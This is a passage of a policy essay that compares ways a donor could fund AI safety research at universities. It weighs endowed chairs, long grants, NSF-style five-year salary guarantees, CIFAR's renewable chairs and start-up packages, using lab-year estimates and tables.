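Such a panel would need a definition of safety research, and any definition written in 2026 may look odd in 2056. Percy Liang's 2017 proposal listed defending models against deceptive inputs as a topic. In 2023, OpenAI's call for proposals emphasised supervising systems more capable than people. If a donor had endowed a chair in 2017 for research on deceptive inputs alone, its holder would have had to ignore the newer problem or stretch the definition to cover it.

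A broad definition of a chair's field doesn't go out of date, but it allows the university to appoint almost anyone. Grosse's chair, in "Technology and Society", would suit a historian of the telephone equally well. The definition didn't require Toronto to choose a safety researcher, and a later dean may want someone from another field.

The donor could define the chair by the harm it is supposed to prevent and leave the methods open. The agreement might require research "to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems", list a few topics as examples, and exclude ordinary work on accuracy and speed. Every ten years, a panel with some members from other universities could revise the examples but not the purpose. This wording would mainly make it harder for a university to appoint someone with no interest in safety. It would not prevent every dispute, since the Robertson gift also stated a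 purpose and people argued about it for six years.

The agreement should also name a second purpose in case the first becomes pointless. If AI systems do nearly all safety research by 2040, the income might pay people to check that research, or go to a different cause.

### Slow failures and quick ones

The lab-year comparison assumed that the new professor would work on safety forever. Suppose instead that there is a fixed chance *d* each year that the post leaves safety for good, whether because of the holder or because of the university. The chance that it is still a safety post after *n* years is

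(1 − d)^n

The professor arrives at the end of year 2, so year 25 is 23 years later. The table uses the same assumptions as before: half of her work is additional, and the four grants produce 3.6 lab-years and nothing afterwards.

| Yearly chance of leaving safety | Chance it is still a safety post at the end of year 25 | Additional lab-years by then | Year in which the line overtakes the grants |
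|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 11 | about 10 |
| 1 percent | 79 percent | 9.8 | 10 to 11 |
| 4 percent | 39 percent | 7.1 | about 12 |
| 8 percent | 15 percent | 4.9 | about 15 |

Nobody knows how often new positions drift away from safety research. Departures to industry alone might account for 0.5 to 3.4 percent a year, but many of those posts would go to another safety researcher, and there are no figures for how often professors change subject. At 4 percent a year, a new position overtakes the grants only about two years later than it would with no drift, but it loses more than a third of its output by year 25. The risk of drift therefore matters most to a donor who is funding the position for its long-term output.

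A donor also finds out much sooner when a grant fails than when an endowed position does. If a professor on a four-year grant has gone back to computer vision, her next progress report will probably show it, and the funder can decline to renew. A safety professor hired in 2028 at the age of 32 might get tenure in 2035, turn to robotics in 2036 and retire in 2063. Over those last 27 years she would receive about $7.3 million from the endowment, more than the original gift. If the university set five-year terms and enforced them, the donor would lose at most $1.35 million before the title and its income passed to someone who works on safety.

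## Gifts that combine the two approaches

A donor can decide the length, conditions and recipient of a gift separately, so the options go beyond a three-year grant for an established professor or a permanent endowment for a new one. For example, a donor can pay a new professor's salary for five years, after which the university takes over, or give an established professor a grant long enough to support a student through a PhD.

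Each of the gifts below addresses a weakness of ordinary grants or endowments, but brings a risk of its own.

| Gift | Weakness it addresses | Rough cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year salary guarantee for a new post | An endowment ties up $6 million in one post | $1.5 million per post | The university drops the post |
| Renewable chair | A permanent title can outlast the holder's interest in safety | About C$114,000 a year in Canada | The chair goes to someone who would have stayed anyway |
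| Start-up money for a planned hire | A new post takes about two years to fill | Perhaps $500,000 per hire | The department would have picked the same person |
| Long grant for most of a lab | Professors go back to old subjects when short grants end | $500,000 a year | The money reaches fewer labs |

### Five years of salary from the NSF

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has used salary guarantees to get American universities to hire in space science. The field had been losing faculty posts for two decades, partly because no single department was responsible for it. NSF's *Faculty Development in the Space Sciences* (2004) offered universities up to $400,000 a year for up to five years to create a tenure-track post. By 2019, NSF had capped funding at $1.5 million per post.

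NSF's *Faculty Development in geoSpace Science (FDSS)* (2023) kept that limit, at $300,000 a year including overheads, and set several conditions that an AI safety donor could copy. A university applies for a post without naming a candidate, and has a year to hire someone. Anyone who holds a tenured or tenure-track job is ineligible, so the university can't give the post to one of its own professors or hire one from elsewhere. The NSF can check the candidate's research plans, and if she leaves, it can stop paying or let the university search again.

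The university must consider her for tenure before the money ends, or at least hold a preliminary review if its rules don't allow a decision that soon. The special conditions don't include a promise to pay her afterwards, but if the university grants her tenure, it has to find the salary.

The results look good. According to the National Academies' *Toward a Thriving Solar and Space Physics Community* (2025), the programme led to 17 hires, with eight from the 2004 competition, two from 2014 and seven from 2019. Only two had left their universities. Nine of the ten hired before 2019 had tenure, and the tenth had become director of a university space physics laboratory.

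There was no comparison group, but ordinary turnover gives a rough benchmark. The turnover rate cited earlier, 6.3 percent a year, falls to about 3.8 percent without retirements. At that rate, about 12 of the 17 would still have been in place in 2023, and 15 were. With so few people, the difference could be luck. Space physicists also get fewer offers from AI companies than safety researchers do, so a safety donor should expect more departures.

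The National Academies found that limiting each university to one award risked leaving a new professor with no colleagues in her subject. It recommended letting past winners apply again and letting universities hire several people at once. A safety donor with money for four posts might therefore do better to fund two at each of two universities than one at each of four.

The NSF was still making awards in 2024, when Georgia Tech (2024) announced one for a post in solar-terrestrial science and space weather. The NSF has since archived the programme.

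### Canada's renewable AI chairs

Canada funds renewable five-year AI chairs. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation supported by governments and private donors, has run the programme since 2017 and uses it to recruit and keep researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, reports 42 awards, which brought the total to 143 chairs. Twenty were renewals, 20 were new appointments and two were nominations. The awards average about C$571,000 each, or C$114,000 a year, so the university presumably still pays most of the professor's salary.

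The funder can decide every five years whether to renew a chair, which an endowment usually doesn't allow. CIFAR's total includes both people it recruited and people it retained, so it doesn't show how many professors Canada gained. Some of the new chairholders may already have worked at their universities before becoming chairs.

Several CIFAR chairs have gone to people known for AI safety, although CIFAR doesn't label any of the recent awards as safety chairs. Yoshua Bengio holds one, and David Duvenaud of Toronto, formerly of Anthropic, had his renewed in 2026. *Advancing AI research in Canada* (Brooks, 2025) lists David Krueger as one of the two new chairholders of October 2025. The other, Zhijing Jin, studies how AI systems reason about cause and effect, and expects some of her work to inform safety measures.

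The chairs leave their holders free to change subject. Liam Paull, a roboticist in Montreal, told Brooks that the money is unrestricted and lets his group do "slow science". David Rolnick said it had supported students working in risky areas that are harder to fund. Both were talking to their funder just after a renewal, so they had little reason to complain. A donor who wanted holders to keep working on safety would have to make renewal depend on it, as with a five-year title on an endowed chair. CIFAR instead funds safety research through a separate programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

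A chair can be renewed only if the funder has the money when its term ends. The chairs awarded in 2026 run until 2031, when the programme's funding cycle ends. CIFAR and Canada's three national AI institutes asked the government for another $186 million to extend the programme to 2036, but The Logic reported that the government did not immediately agree. A private donor can avoid this problem by setting aside the money for one renewal when making the gift.

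### Start-up money for a planned hire

A donor can also offer start-up money to a department that is already hiring in AI, on condition that it chooses a safety researcher. A department advertising in autumn 2026 could have a professor on campus by autumn 2027, a year earlier than with a newly created position.

At $500,000 per hire, $6 million would pay for 12 start-up packages, and the universities would pay all 12 salaries permanently. Most of these gifts might not affect who gets hired. But an endowed post with 50 percent additionality adds only half a safety professor on average, so the start-up money would add more if it changed the outcome of even one of the 12 searches.

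That comparison may overstate the value of start-up money, because the successful candidate might have taken a safety job elsewhere. A department also has little reason to employ a weaker candidate for 30 years in return for $500,000. The offer is most likely to matter when the department ranks two people about equally. Even if the department would have hired the safety researcher anyway, the money could pay for students she would otherwise have had to fund with a grant in another field.

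Education News Canada (2026) reports a larger investment of this kind by Amii, the national AI institute in Edmonton. Amii is giving the University of Alberta C$30 million over five years for a recruitment drive that will add 20 AI chairs. Divided evenly, that is C$300,000 a year for each chair. The chairs are for AI in general, so a donor who wants to fund safety would need to put a narrower condition on the gift.

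### Longer grants and what professors would do with them

A long grant to an established professor keeps the early start of a pivot grant and gives her time to learn the subject. Suppose a donor pays for two six-year grants of $500,000 a year instead of four three-year ones. In return, each professor puts 80 percent of her lab on safety instead of half. If 60 percent of the work is additional, the donor gets

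2 labs × 6 years × 0.8 of each lab × 0.6 additional = 5.8 lab-years

compared with 3.6 from the shorter grants. All of the gain comes from the larger share of each lab. The length matters because a professor is more likely to move most of her students if they can finish their degrees on the grant. The donor pays for this by backing two professors instead of four, so there are fewer people who might stay in safety after the money ends.

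Would a longer or larger grant change what professors do even without such a condition? In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) put a version of this question to professors in all fields at about 150 large American research universities. They emailed 131,672 people and analysed 4,175 responses, 703 of them from engineering, mathematics and related fields. Only 3.3 percent of those contacted completed the survey, but their publication and grant records were similar to everyone else's.

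The survey asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant for any research they liked, with the size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years) set at random. Professors chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make. Sixty-one percent chose expanding ongoing projects, 53 percent pursuing riskier projects, 36 percent working faster, 33 percent pursuing projects less related to their current work, and 17 percent improving accuracy.

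Raising the grant from $500,000 to $2 million increased the share of professors who chose to expand ongoing projects by about 3.6 percentage points. It also seemed to lower the share choosing new directions by about 2.2 points, but that result was no longer statistically significant once Myers and Tham adjusted for the number of effects they tested. Grant length had no clear effect on either choice.

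Doubling a grant's length raised willingness to take risks by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure. This is a reason to give long grants to senior professors, and it weakens the case for extending junior professors' start-up money to encourage them to attempt harder safety problems.

Professors cared much more about a grant's size than its length. On average, they would give up only about $57,000 of a $780,000 grant to make it a year longer. A donor who offers extra years in place of money may therefore attract few applicants, though those who do apply might want to work on slow research.

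The survey asked about a hypothetical grant with no required subject, so it doesn't test how professors would respond to a real grant restricted to safety. It does suggest that a donor shouldn't rely on a larger or longer grant to bring professors into the field. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 percent altered the choices by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than what the winners do. But an earlier study they cite found that leading biomedical scientists with long grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were more likely to change direction than similar scientists funded by the NIH. Those grants were also larger and had fewer constraints, though, so their length may not be the reason.

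### Four guarantees or one endowment

The $6 million that would endow one chair would also pay for four posts on the NSF's terms:

4 posts × 5 years × $300,000 = $6,000,000

After an assistant professor's $183,000 in salary and benefits, each post has $117,000 a year left for students and computing, before overheads.

With the earlier comparison's arrival date, two-year build-up and 50 percent additionality, each lab has done four lab-years of work when the guarantees end after year 7. Together the four have produced

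4 labs × 4 lab-years × 0.5 additional = 8 lab-years

The endowed professor has produced 2. What happens next depends on how many universities keep the posts and leave them in safety.

| | Additional lab-years by year 7 | By year 25 | Each year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four guarantees, all posts kept | 8 | 44 | 2 |
| Four guarantees, two kept | 8 | 26 | 1 |
| Four guarantees, one kept | 8 | 17 | 0.5 |
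| Four guarantees, none kept | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| One endowment | 2 | 11 | 0.5 |

If all four universities keep their posts, the guarantees produce four times as much research as the endowment. If none does, the total from the guarantees is still higher until year 19. By year 25 it is three lab-years lower, and the donor has no capital left.

The damage to students would be worse than the table shows. Those who start when the professor arrives need until the end of year 8 to finish, so if the university cuts the position after year 7, even the first group loses its adviser a year before finishing. A donor could prevent some of this by spreading the same $1.5 million over seven years, paying $300,000 a year for three years and then $150,000 a year for four. That would support the first students through a six-year PhD and let the university take on the cost gradually.

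On these assumptions, the guarantees are ahead of the endowment at year 25 if each post has more than about an 8 percent chance of surviving. One of the four posts has to survive for the guarantees to match the endowment's output in later years. In the NSF programme, at least eight of the ten professors hired before 2019 were still at their universities, so both thresholds look low.

The table is too favourable to the guarantees in two ways. Once the guarantees end, four full labs will need about $1.2 million a year in outside money if each costs $300,000 to run, far more than one lab would need. The donor also loses any influence when the guarantees end, while the terms of an endowment can still apply.

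### Objections from universities and candidates

Universities may refuse to take on the later cost. A professor hired at 32 whose guarantee ends at 37 might stay another 30 years. At $183,000 a year, the university would pay about $5.5 million in exchange for $1.5 million. But the NSF expected to make only three to five awards in 2004, and the competition led to eight hires, so plenty of universities were willing then. Wisconsin and others that are adding AI posts may be willing now, while a university that is freezing hiring will probably refuse.

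The universities that accept most readily may be those that would have created the post anyway. George Mason University had already started a space weather programme and expected to add three posts when it asked the NSF to pay for one. The award was $872,293, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. The professor received tenure, and the programme grew from five graduate students to more than 25, but much of this might have happened without the NSF. The award to UCLA more likely made a difference. Its space science faculty had been shrinking and, according to Grantome's summary of the award, state budget problems had prevented it from replacing people.

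This makes the best row of the table less likely than it looks, because a university that keeps its post may have wanted it all along. But if all four posts survive, the guarantees match the endowment's 11 lab-years at year 25 even if only 12.5 percent of the posts' work is additional.

Candidates may distrust a post whose funding has an end date. A safety researcher choosing between a university and an AI company might reasonably worry that her department will find reasons to deny her tenure just as the donor's money runs out. The NSF's record is reassuring, but few candidates will know about it. The university can ease most of this worry by advertising an ordinary tenure-track job and stating in the offer letter that it will pay the full salary from year six. If it won't put that in writing, the candidate is right to be suspicious, and the donor should fund a different university.
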